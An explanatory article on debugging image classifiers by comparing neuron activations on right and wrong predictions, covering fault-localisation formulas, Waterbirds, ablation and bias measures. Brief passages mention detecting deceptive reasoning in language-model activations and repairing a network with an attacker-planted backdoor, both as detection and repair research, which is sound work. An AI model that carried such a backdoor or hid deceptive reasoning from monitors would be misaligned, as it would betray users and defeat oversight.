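# Finding the neurons behind misclassifications and bias by comparing correct and incorrect predictions

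## What does it mean to look for an error inside a network?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on labelled examples rather than from a programmer. When such a network classifies a gull as a landbird, a developer can't find the reason by reading the code, but can read the numbers that every internal unit produced for that gull and for all the gulls the network classified correctly. One way to debug the network is to compare these numbers, pick out the units that behave differently when the answer is wrong, work out what those units respond to, and then test whether they cause the mistakes.

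### From neurons to a decision

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) describes a neuron as a computing unit that applies a nonlinear function to its inputs and passes the result to the next layer. This result is the neuron's activation. Each connection between neurons has a weight, which sets how strongly one neuron's activation affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors on its training data. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a neuron is a filter, or channel, that scans the whole image and produces one value per position. The average or maximum of those values serves as its activation for the image. Papers on the subject also call neurons "units" or "neural features".

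Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, split a trained classifier into two parts. Everything up to the second-last layer is a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of activations. The decision layer then turns that list into one score per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. It does so by weighted addition:

$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j w_{j,k}\,a_j + b_k$$

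Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{j,k}$ is the weight from that neuron to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Because the relation is linear, a neuron's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight to that class. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) uses this fact to measure the importance of features in this layer.

We can imagine a network with three neurons before the decision layer and constants of zero, which is given an image of a gull in front of a bamboo forest.

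| Neuron responds to | Activation | Weight to waterbird | Weight to landbird | Contribution to waterbird | Contribution to landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Open water | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Foliage | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| Logit | | | | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The network predicts "landbird" by a margin of 1.5. The bill neuron moved the margin 3.0 points towards the right answer and the foliage neuron moved it 4.5 points towards the wrong one, so the foliage neuron seems to be the cause of the error. At half its activation, the logits would be 1.25 and 0.5 and the prediction would be right. But the prediction would also be right if the water neuron had an activation of 1.0, since the logits would then be 2.0 and 1.5. So although the sum gives each neuron's exact contribution to the score, it leaves some choice about which neuron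 to blame. Ju and colleagues therefore distinguish excessive activations (the foliage) from insufficient ones (the missing water).

This calculation is exact only for the neurons that feed the decision layer. Earlier neurons act through more nonlinear layers, so no single weight links them to a class. Eniser and colleagues score neurons in all the hidden layers, using only whether each neuron was active and whether the network's answer was right.

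### Isolated mistakes, confusions and biases

A single misclassified picture is a poor place to start looking for the neurons behind an error. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 neurons in its second-last layer. If a neuron counts as unusual when its value falls outside the range that covers 95% of its values, then an average picture has about a hundred unusual neurons, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. One picture therefore doesn't show which of them caused the error. The label may also be wrong, rather than the network's prediction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, includes results on a version of a standard bird dataset with corrected labels.

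A systematic confusion between two classes provides more evidence. Suppose a scene classifier repeatedly misclassifies youth hostels as bedrooms. One would naturally compare these errors with the youth hostels it classified correctly (the comparison set). Keeping the true class fixed matters because comparing misclassified hostels with correctly classified bedrooms would mix the causes of the error with ordinary differences between hostels and bedrooms.

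Bias, in the sense that matters here, means that one group of inputs fails more often than others. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, puts this as a comparison of error rates within a class $y$:

$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

A network is biased if it misclassifies images of a class that have some attribute much more often than images of the same class without it. The attribute might be the angle of an X-ray or the demographic group of the patient. This definition applies regardless of which wrong answer the network gives. If the only classes are waterbirds and landbirds, every misclassified waterbird is labeled a landbird, so a bias against some waterbirds will also appear as a confusion of waterbirds with landbirds.

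### Spurious features and the Waterbirds dataset

Many such biases come from what appeared alongside a class in the training data. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. Their opening example is a network that learned cows mostly from pictures of green pastures and failed to recognize cows on sandy beaches. A spurious feature can also lead a classifier to report an object that is absent. Ju and colleagues give the example of a water jet, which often accompanies a fireboat and can lead a classifier to answer "fireboat" when no boat is in the picture.

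The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

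| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

In 2019, a ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a figure called worst-group accuracy. The gap can be this large because Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. A similar gap appeared on a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare. The same standard training gave 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy.

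In the same experiment, the network was right on 100% of the Waterbirds training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds. The training set therefore had no wrong predictions to compare with the right ones, so the errors have to come from images that the network has not seen.

Waterbirds is a much easier benchmark than it used to be. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% for group DRO, which trains against the loss of the worst group, and 92.3% for DFR, which retrains only the decision layer. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% even when every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. Waterbirds still has an advantage over natural datasets for the search inside the network, because the experimenter added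 the spurious feature and knows what a correct diagnosis should identify.

### The procedure in five steps

Published methods differ in detail, and some merge or skip steps, but the full procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the network on labelled images from outside the training set, and separate the right predictions from the wrong ones. On Waterbirds, one pile might hold waterbirds called landbirds, and the comparison set would hold waterbirds called waterbirds.
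2. Record the activation of every neuron in the chosen layers for every image.
3. Score each neuron by how differently it behaves in the two piles. A suspiciousness score, for instance, rises when a neuron is active on wrong predictions and inactive on right ones. The neurons with the highest scores are the flagged neurons.
4. Find out what each flagged neuron responds to and give it a label, such as "bamboo". The simplest way is to look at the images that activate it most.
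5. Intervene. Change the activations or weights of the flagged neurons, run the network again, and see whether the errors disappear while the right answers stay.

The first four steps are observation and the fifth is an experiment. Eniser and colleagues describe suspiciousness as a correlation between a neuron's behaviour and the pattern of failures, but the Waterbirds dataset shows that such a correlation may mean little. Models misclassify waterbirds more often in front of bamboo, so any neuron that responds to bamboo will be more active on the failures. That includes a neuron with equal weights to both classes, which adds the same amount to each logit and cannot affect the choice between them. Checking the weights is enough to rule out such a neuron in the last layer, but ruling out a neuron in an earlier layer requires an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and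 colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to current language models. A detector may flag deceptive reasoning in a model's activations, but finding out whether this is a false alarm requires a targeted intervention.

Step 4 can involve a kind of experiment. Some researchers generate an image from scratch to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. This establishes what causes the neuron to fire, but not what effect its firing has.

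Singla and Feizi object to step 1 because a network may use a spurious feature and still be right, if the feature is present in nearly every test picture. Comparing right and wrong predictions will then miss the neuron for that feature, because the neuron has little connection with failure. They therefore ignored errors and ranked neurons by their average contribution to a class (mean activation times weight). Crowdworkers then judged the top five neurons for each of 232 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious for their class, spread over 93 classes.

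The objection is serious for ordinary datasets. It applies only partly to Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, the held-out images used for tuning. If they had kept the training proportions, only about 13 of the validation set's 266 waterbirds would have been on land, and a 40% error rate on those images would have left around five mistakes to study.

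### Where the idea came from

Steps 1 to 3 come from ordinary software testing. In *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, Jones, Harrold and Stasko presented Tarantula, a tool that colours each statement of a program according to how often passed and failed tests execute it. Their small example program should return the middle of three numbers but has a bug on line 7. Five tests pass and one fails. The failed test runs line 7, but so does a passed test in which two of the numbers are equal and the bug does no harm. Flagging only the statements run exclusively by failed tests would therefore find nothing. Tarantula instead compares the percentage of failed tests that run each statement with the percentage of passed tests that do, which makes line 7 the reddest, or most suspicious, line in the program.

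Eniser and colleagues applied this to networks, treating an active neuron like an executed statement and a wrong prediction like a failed test. The analogy is loose in at least two respects. Activation is a matter of degree, so the tester must choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active, whereas a statement either runs or does not. Also, a program may have a single faulty line, but a network's output depends on the combined effects of many neurons. Eniser and colleagues therefore look for a set of suspicious neurons and see limited value in finding a single one.

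The labelling in step 4 comes from research on vision networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) labelled individual units by measuring how well each one's activity matched known visual concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the same method and found a unit that detects airplanes in a network that had learned only to name scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar", without any airplane labels. If single neurons can represent concepts people have words for, a list of flagged neurons might be readable as an explanation of an error.

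### Ablation and polysemantic neurons

The most common intervention is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average and leaving the rest of the network alone. Bau and colleagues set units to zero in a layer of 512. They first removed the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. These units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

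An overall accuracy score can hide the effect of an ablation. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Such experiments show that a few neurons can be necessary for right answers. Whether particular neurons produce wrong answers is a separate question, and using ablation to answer it has its own difficulties. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes that the effect of disturbing a neuron can depend on which others are disturbed with it.

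Labels have a different weakness, which is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no subtle feature common to all three. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another, from the second-last layer of a ResNet-50, that fires for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. To count a neuron as polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that interventions on it affect the model's behaviour for each of the unrelated concepts.

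A neuron that responds to more than one thing causes two problems when comparing correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose the foliage neuron in the invented example also responds to green plumage. An investigator who labels it from the images that activate it most strongly may write "foliage", even though plumage activated it in the errors. Ablating the neuron would then remove both responses, so a change in the error rate would not show which one was responsible. Partly for this reason, interpretability researchers have increasingly turned from single neurons to features, which in the technical sense are often directions in the space of activations that combine many neurons.

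## How is a neuron scored from right and wrong predictions?

The simplest scores ignore how strongly a neuron fires and count only whether it fires. Eniser and colleagues took this approach in DeepFault. They call a neuron active on an image if its activation exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Every neuron in the hidden layers then gets four counts:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
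| Neuron active | $A_w$ | $A_r$ |
| Neuron inactive | $I_w$ | $I_r$ |

The four counts add up to the number of images. Eniser and colleagues count separately for each class, because images of the same class tend to activate similar neurons. A formula turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. If two neurons tie, the one nearer the output ranks higher.

### Three formulas that disagree

DeepFault borrows three formulas from software testing:

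$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{A_w}{A_w+I_w}}{\dfrac{A_w}{A_w+I_w}+\dfrac{A_r}{A_r+I_r}}$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{A_w}{\sqrt{(A_w+I_w)(A_w+A_r)}} \qquad D^{*} = \frac{A_w^{\,3}}{A_r+I_w}$$

The exponent in D* is adjustable, and Eniser and colleagues used 3, a common choice in software testing.

To see how the formulas differ, suppose a network makes 40 wrong and 160 right predictions. Neuron A is active on most of the wrong predictions but also on many of the right ones. Neuron B is active on only a quarter of the wrong predictions and on none of the right ones.

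| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on wrong predictions (of 40) | 30 | 10 |
| Active on right predictions (of 160) | 60 | 0 |
| Tarantula | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Ochiai | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D* | 386 | 33 |

By Tarantula B is worse, by D* A is much worse, and by Ochiai they are equal.

Tarantula takes the rate at which a neuron fires on wrong predictions and divides it by the sum of its rates on wrong and right predictions. Neuron A fires on 75% of the wrong predictions and 37.5% of the right ones, so its score is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.375) = 0.67. A neuron that fires only on wrong predictions gets the maximum score of 1.0, even if it fires on very few of them. This is a problem in large layers, where many neurons can get a perfect score by chance. If a neuron fires on two of the 200 images at random, there is about a 3.9% chance that both are errors, so we'd expect about 39 of 1,000 such neurons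 to score 1.0.

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of errors on which the neuron fired and the share of its firings that coincided with errors. These shares are 75% and 33% for A, and 25% and 100% for B. Both pairs multiply to 0.25, so both neurons score 0.5. A neuron that fired on two errors and nothing else would score only 0.22.

D* gives the most weight to the number of errors on which the neuron fired, because it cubes that number. As a result, a neuron that is active on all 200 images has a D* of 40³ / 160 = 400, which is higher than A's, even though its activity carries no information about which images the network gets wrong. The same neuron scores 0.5 on Tarantula and 0.45 on Ochiai, both below A's scores.

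I think whether A or B is worse depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to explain most of the errors would start with A, and one who wants a reliable sign of a particular kind of error would start with B.

### What DeepFault's tests measured

Eniser and colleagues tried the three formulas on six small networks. Three classified handwritten digits from MNIST, with 95.0 to 96.6% accuracy. The other three classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes such as dog, bird and car), with 70.1 to 76.1% accuracy. For each network they flagged neurons, took images that the network had classified correctly, and altered them slightly so that the flagged neurons became more active. They then measured accuracy on the altered images and compared it with what happened when they picked the neurons at random. With ten neurons, the accuracies were as follows:

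| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

Lower accuracy means the chosen neurons had more effect. On MNIST, all three formulas beat random choice by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula did best overall, and D* did no better than random choice.

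Eniser and colleagues attribute the failure of D* to the location of the neurons it flagged. On the third CIFAR-10 network, D* flagged mostly neurons in early layers, unlike Tarantula, and neurons in later layers have more influence on the answer. Another possible reason is that D* scores an always-active neuron higher than a neuron with A's firing rates at the error rates of the CIFAR-10 networks (24 to 30%), but lower at those of the MNIST networks (3 to 5%). This is a guess, and checking it would require the firing rates of the neurons that D* flagged.

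The bigger problem is that this test includes none of the network's original errors. The low accuracies show that the flagged neurons can influence the answer, but not that they caused the mistakes that got them flagged. For example, making a neuron that supports the digit 8 more active on an image of a 3 may well change the answer to 8, whether or not that neuron contributed to the network's earlier misreadings of 3s. A test of whether the flagged neurons caused the original errors would reduce their activations on those errors and check whether this corrects more errors than doing the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers.

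Software testers can check a method by running it on a program whose bugs they already know, but an ordinary trained network has no list of known faulty neurons. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) used known faults to test four tools that look for faults in the code of deep-learning programs rather than in neurons. The best average recall was 0.31 and the best average precision was 0.23, so the tools missed most of the known faults, and most of what they reported was not among them.

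### From single neurons to paths

Because early neurons act only through later layers, scoring neurons one at a time may miss how an error develops. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look for suspicious paths through the network. Their method, NP-SBFL, works in three stages:

1. For each image, estimate how much every neuron contributed to the answer. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the logit and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each one added. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, so that the shares in every layer add up to the logit.
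2. In each layer, keep the smallest set of neurons whose shares together exceed a chosen fraction of the logit. These are the critical neurons for that image, and only they enter the four counts.
3. Score the neurons, take the most suspicious few in each layer, and link them into a path from input to output.

The second stage improves on DeepFault by removing neurons that fire during errors but contribute nothing to the answer. It still keeps some neurons that don't affect the choice between classes. For example, a neuron with equal weights to waterbird and landbird may contribute a large share of the landbird logit and so count as critical.

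Hashemifar and colleagues report a fault detection rate of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula, against 89.90% for the best version of DeepFault (with Ochiai). I wouldn't read much into the difference. The rate is the share of misclassified altered images that activate the flagged neurons, and the method altered the images to activate those neurons. NP-SBFL also changed the MNIST images about twice as much as DeepFault did, which by itself makes misclassification more likely.

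Their experiments are more informative about how far different formulas flag the same neurons. Besides Tarantula and Ochiai, they used a formula called Barinel, which is the share of a neuron's firings that coincide with errors:

$$\text{Barinel} = 1 - \frac{A_r}{A_w+A_r}$$

On a given test set, Tarantula and Barinel both depend only on the ratio of $A_w$ to $A_r$, and both rise with it, so they must rank neurons in the same order. Consistent with this, the two formulas gave identical detection rates when Hashemifar and colleagues reran DeepFault. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the flagged neurons are the right ones.

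In the path version, however, the detection rate with one neuron per layer on the first MNIST network was 94% with Tarantula and 4% with Barinel. The two formulas can't produce such a gap from the same counts, so it presumably comes from how the program handles ties or neurons that never fire.

The rerun's results also differ from the original DeepFault results. Tarantula had been the best formula on CIFAR-10, but in the rerun with ten neurons, none of the altered CIFAR-10 images activated the neurons it flagged, while 81 to 100% activated the neurons flagged by Ochiai. Hashemifar and colleagues also found that NP-SBFL flags neurons that DeepFault misses, especially in more complex networks. The list of flagged neurons therefore depends a good deal on the formula and the implementation, and none of these experiments can show which list is right.

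### Starting from the feature instead of the error

Tarantula compares how often a neuron was active in wrong predictions and in right ones. Another option is to calculate how often the network was wrong when the neuron was active and when it was inactive. In the invented example, the network is wrong on 20% of all images, 33% of those where A is active and 9% of those where A is inactive. For B, the error rate is 100% when it is active and 16% when it is inactive.

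*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Barlow, a method based on this reverse question. For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the network fails. It then fits a small decision tree, which splits the images into groups by whether a feature is above or below a cut-off learned from the data.

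Barlow ranks the groups by multiplying the error rate within each group by the share of all errors that fall in it. This gives 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.25 for the images on which A is active, and 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.25 for B. The product is the square of the Ochiai score, so A and B tie under both measures. Barlow also considers the images where a feature is weak or absent.

DeepFault's formulas can only flag neurons that are active too often on errors, so they can miss a neuron whose weak activation is linked to errors. For example, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of the purses in ImageNet. Where a feature that responds to buckles was weak, it misclassified 42% of them, and this group accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% where the feature was strong. If we treat the buckle feature as a neuron and use Barlow's cut-off as the threshold, its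 Tarantula score is about 0.37. A neuron with no connection to errors scores 0.5, so DeepFault would not flag this one, even though the purse errors seem to occur because something the network relies on is missing.

Barlow can group images by their true class, as with the purses, or by the network's prediction. Grouping by prediction shows when a given prediction is more likely to be wrong. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" (a breed of dog), it was wrong 21% of the time overall, but 32% of the time when a feature for dog collars was weak.

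Singla and colleagues looked for groups with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above that of the class and with at least 20% of the class's errors. When they grouped images by true class, the top-ranked group met both conditions in at least 60% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used training images because ImageNet has about 1,300 of them per class and only 50 validation images, and a larger sample helps rule out chance. About 600 purse images lack a strong buckle feature, and an 11-point gap in a group that large is very unlikely to be chance, even for the best of 2,048 features.

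Barlow takes its features from a second ResNet-50, not from the network that makes the mistakes. This second network is trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. The failing network may have no buckle neuron. Barlow therefore describes which pictures the failing network gets wrong, but not which of its neurons are involved. Singla and colleagues call the analysis correlational and name causal studies as the next step.

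### What a threshold discards

Hashemifar and colleagues criticise DeepFault's threshold as arbitrary, but they also use a threshold, which they set at zero. The choice of threshold can greatly change a neuron's score. Suppose the foliage neuron from the misclassified gull example has an activation of 1.5 on every gull the network gets wrong and 0.5 on every gull it gets right. With a threshold of zero, the neuron is active on every image, and Tarantula gives it 0.5, the same score as a neuron unrelated to the errors. With a threshold of 1, the neuron is active only on the misclassified gulls, and Tarantula gives it 1.0.

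Convolutional networks make this worse when they average a neuron's values over all positions. In many networks these values can't be negative, so one positive value anywhere in the image makes the average positive. With a threshold of zero, most neurons may then count as active on most images.

Counting works better where "active" has a natural yes-or-no meaning. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies Tarantula to robots by dividing the robot's workspace into small cubes and recording whether the tip of its tool enters each cube in successful and failed attempts.

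For neurons, it seems better to keep the amounts. One could subtract a neuron's median activation on right predictions from its median on wrong ones, or train a sparse classifier to predict errors from all the activations at once. (With a sparse classifier, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns, the selected neurons may predict errors well without being the only ones that could.)

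Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*, use averages and variances. They work with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and score the 3,072 neurons in the middle of the last block's feed-forward layer. The score multiplies two numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One is the neuron's average activation on the errors. The other measures how differently it varies on right and wrong predictions:

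$$\text{VDiff}_i = \left|\,\sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{right}}_{ij}| - \sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{wrong}}_{ij}|\,\right|$$

Here $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, which is large when their activations rise and fall together, and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$. A neuron gets a high score only if its average activation on the errors is high and its variability changes.

Repair experiments give the score some support. Ishimoto and colleagues used it to help choose 472 weights to adjust, which corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted kind of error on new images. Adjusting 472 random weights corrected 8.3%. The neuron score may not account for most of that gap, because they combined it with two measures from an earlier repair method, Arachne. But their method repaired more errors than a version of Arachne that adjusted the same number of weights, so the neuron score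 seems to help.

I'm less convinced that the score identifies neurons connected specifically with the errors. In one of the paper's tests, the wrong predictions were 19 images of one class that the network mistook for one other class, while the right predictions came from all 100 classes. Images of a hundred classes vary more than images of one, so a large difference in variability may only mark neurons that distinguish between classes. Nineteen images are also far too few to estimate how 3,072 neurons vary together. Comparing the errors with correctly classified images of the same class would remove the difference in class variety, but there would still be too few errors.

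Other recent methods score what a neuron or weight contributes to the output rather than how active it is. *FairFLRep* (2025), which aims to correct unfair treatment of demographic groups, uses right and wrong predictions to score each weight in the last layer by how strongly it affects the output and how much changing it would affect the error. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates each neuron's contribution by approximating Shapley values, which divide a joint result fairly among its contributors. This is meant to distinguish neurons that push the output towards the error from those that are merely active.

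That is the right distinction to draw, and activity counts can't draw it. However, the main example of Sun and colleagues is a network with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted), and there they compare the faulty network with a clean one on the same input. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its contributions in the two networks:

$$C_j = \left|S_j^{\text{faulty}} - S_j^{\text{clean}}\right|$$

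This avoids having to find comparable images, since the image is the same in both cases. But a developer whose network mistakes waterbirds for landbirds usually has no clean copy of the network that classifies waterbirds correctly.

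## When does a difference in activation point to bias?

A neuron can seem to contribute to errors or bias merely because the wrong and right predictions come from different classes. Suppose a network classifies 100 images from a hard class and 100 from an easy class, and one neuron responds to something common in the hard class.

| | Wrong predictions | Neuron active on | Right predictions | Neuron active on |
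|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard class | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Easy class | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Pooled | 50 | 37 (74%) | 150 | 63 (42%) |

In the pooled data, the neuron is active on 74% of the errors and 42% of the correct predictions, which gives it a Tarantula score of 0.64. Within each class, it is active equally often on errors and correct predictions, so its score is 0.5. The pooled difference arises because the neuron is active more often on the hard class, which supplies 80% of the errors but only 40% of the correct predictions. The neuron's activation therefore helps predict an image's class but doesn't explain why the network misclassifies the image.

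### Choosing the comparison set

The obvious remedy is to hold something fixed, but what should it be? The Waterbirds validation set, as Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, list it, has 133 waterbirds on each background, 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water. Imagine a network that makes the following predictions on it:

| Group | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 53 | 80 |
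| Waterbird on water | 7 | 126 |
| Landbird on water | 93 | 373 |
| Landbird on land | 5 | 462 |

Imagine also a land neuron, which is active on every land background, and a bill neuron, which is active on every waterbird. We want to know why the network calls waterbirds landbirds. The land neuron is the one to find, and here is how often each neuron is active under four different comparisons:

| Comparison | Land neuron, wrong / right | Bill neuron, wrong / right |
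|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 37% / 52% | 38% / 20% |
| True class fixed (waterbirds) | 88% / 39% | 100% / 100% |
| Predicted class fixed ("landbird") | 88% / 55% | 100% / 0% |
| True class and background fixed (waterbirds on land) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Pooling landbirds and waterbirds makes the land neuron look unbiased and the bill neuron look like a possible source of bias. This happens because landbirds on water account for most of the errors, so they outweigh the waterbirds.

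Holding the true class fixed gives the right answer, because both sides of the comparison then contain only waterbirds, and a neuron can't show a large difference in activation merely by detecting waterbirds.

If we hold the predicted class fixed, we compare waterbirds that the network called landbirds with landbirds it classified correctly. The bill neuron now shows the largest possible difference, although its activation makes the error less likely. The land neuron's difference shrinks because many of the real landbirds are on land too, and it would shrink further on data with the training proportions. This comparison is still useful to someone who has only the network's answer and wants to know when to distrust it, because it finds the features that separate false "landbird" answers from true ones.

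Fixing the true class also worked better for Barlow, the decision-tree method from the previous section. With the simplest trees and a standard network, Singla and colleagues found a notable concentration of errors in 60% of ImageNet classes when they fixed the true class, but only 21% when they fixed the prediction.

The last row of the table shows that a comparison can hold too much constant. Comparing waterbirds on land with each other may reveal which are hard to recognise, but every image has a land background, so the land neuron's activation can't differ. A good comparison set matches the errors on everything except the feature that might be responsible. But a developer who doesn't yet know which feature that is can't be sure of leaving it free to vary.

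### Matching similar subgroups

In *VISCUIT*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) describe a visual tool of the same name that matches groups of images using the network's own activations. It forms the groups with a clustering method that Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *UDIS*. The method starts with every image as its own cluster, described by its activations in the second-to-last layer, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. VisCUIT picks out the clusters on which the network's accuracy is less than half its overall accuracy and pairs each with the well-performing cluster whose average activations are closest.

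The tool then compares neurons in every layer. For each image, it selects neurons in a layer, starting with the most active, until they account for more than 3% of the layer's total activation. A neuron's score for a cluster is the share of the cluster's images for which it is selected. The screen shows the neurons in three columns, according to whether they score high only in the weak cluster, only in the strong cluster, or in both.

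Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on a ResNet-50 that predicts whether a person is smiling. They had deliberately biased its training data so that black hair and smiling occurred together more often. One weak cluster, with an accuracy of 36.4%, contained black-haired people, many of whom the network misclassified as smiling. The strong cluster matched with it had an accuracy of 86.1%. Neurons for the area near the forehead were highly active in the weak cluster, while neurons for the mouth were highly active in the strong cluster. This fits the bias in the training data, though the users who diagnose it in the paper are hypothetical.

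The comparison only loosely separates wrong predictions from right ones. More than a third of the predictions in the weak cluster are right, and a neuron that is equally active on all the images in that cluster gets the highest score.

The matching may also bring back the problem of a fixed prediction. The decision layer computes its scores from the same activations that VisCUIT uses to measure similarity, so neighbouring clusters will tend to get the same answer. In a two-class task, if two clusters get the same answer and it is right for one and wrong for the other, their true classes must differ. The strong cluster in the example may therefore consist largely of people who are smiling. Mouth neurons would then be more active there because of the smiles, whether or not the network had underused the mouths in the weak cluster. A developer could check this by comparing clusters with the same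 mix of true classes.

### Comparing whole classes

DeepInspect, from Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, does without labels, and so without any division into right and wrong. It groups images by the class the network predicts. For each class it calculates the share of images on which each neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. The distance between classes $a$ and $b$ is

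$$\Delta(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i \big(P(N_i\mid a)-P(N_i\mid b)\big)^2}$$

where $P(N_i\mid a)$ is the share for neuron $i$ in class $a$. A small distance suggests that the network has not learned to tell the two classes apart. The warning sign here is thus a similarity in activation, where the other methods look for a difference.

Tian and colleagues checked the warnings against actual mistakes. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that can each have several labels, the network confused 178 of the 3,160 pairs of classes unusually often. DeepInspect flagged 394 pairs, including 138 of the 178. The closest 1% of pairs were all among the 178. On ImageNet, only 5% of the flagged pairs were confused unusually often, rising to 21% for the closest 1%. A simpler baseline, which compares two classes' weights in the decision layer, reached 32% at the same 1% cutoff.

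Part of the success on COCO may come from how the activation patterns are computed. Here, confusion means that the network predicts two objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse, when only one is present. Every picture for which it predicts both counts towards both classes, which makes their activation patterns more alike.

For bias, DeepInspect compares the distances of two classes from a third:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{|d_a-d_b|}{d_a+d_b}$$

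Here $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the distances of classes $a$ and $b$ from the third class.

Tian and colleagues noticed that one network often mistook a man with a baby for a woman, and that "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man". They measure this bias as the difference between the two distances divided by their sum, so distances of 2 and 6 give 4/8, or 0.5. For each pair of classes, they average the bias over every other class, then flag the pairs with the highest averages. On COCO, 47% of the flagged pairs had unusually unequal error rates, compared with 10% of pairs picked at random.

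The formula gives a bias value whenever one class resembles a third class more than another does. One of the largest values on ImageNet was between Eskimo dogs and rapeseed with respect to Siberian huskies. The network confuses the two dogs but doesn't confuse huskies with rapeseed, and few people would call that unfair. The value can indicate bias only for classes that ought to be treated alike, such as men and women.

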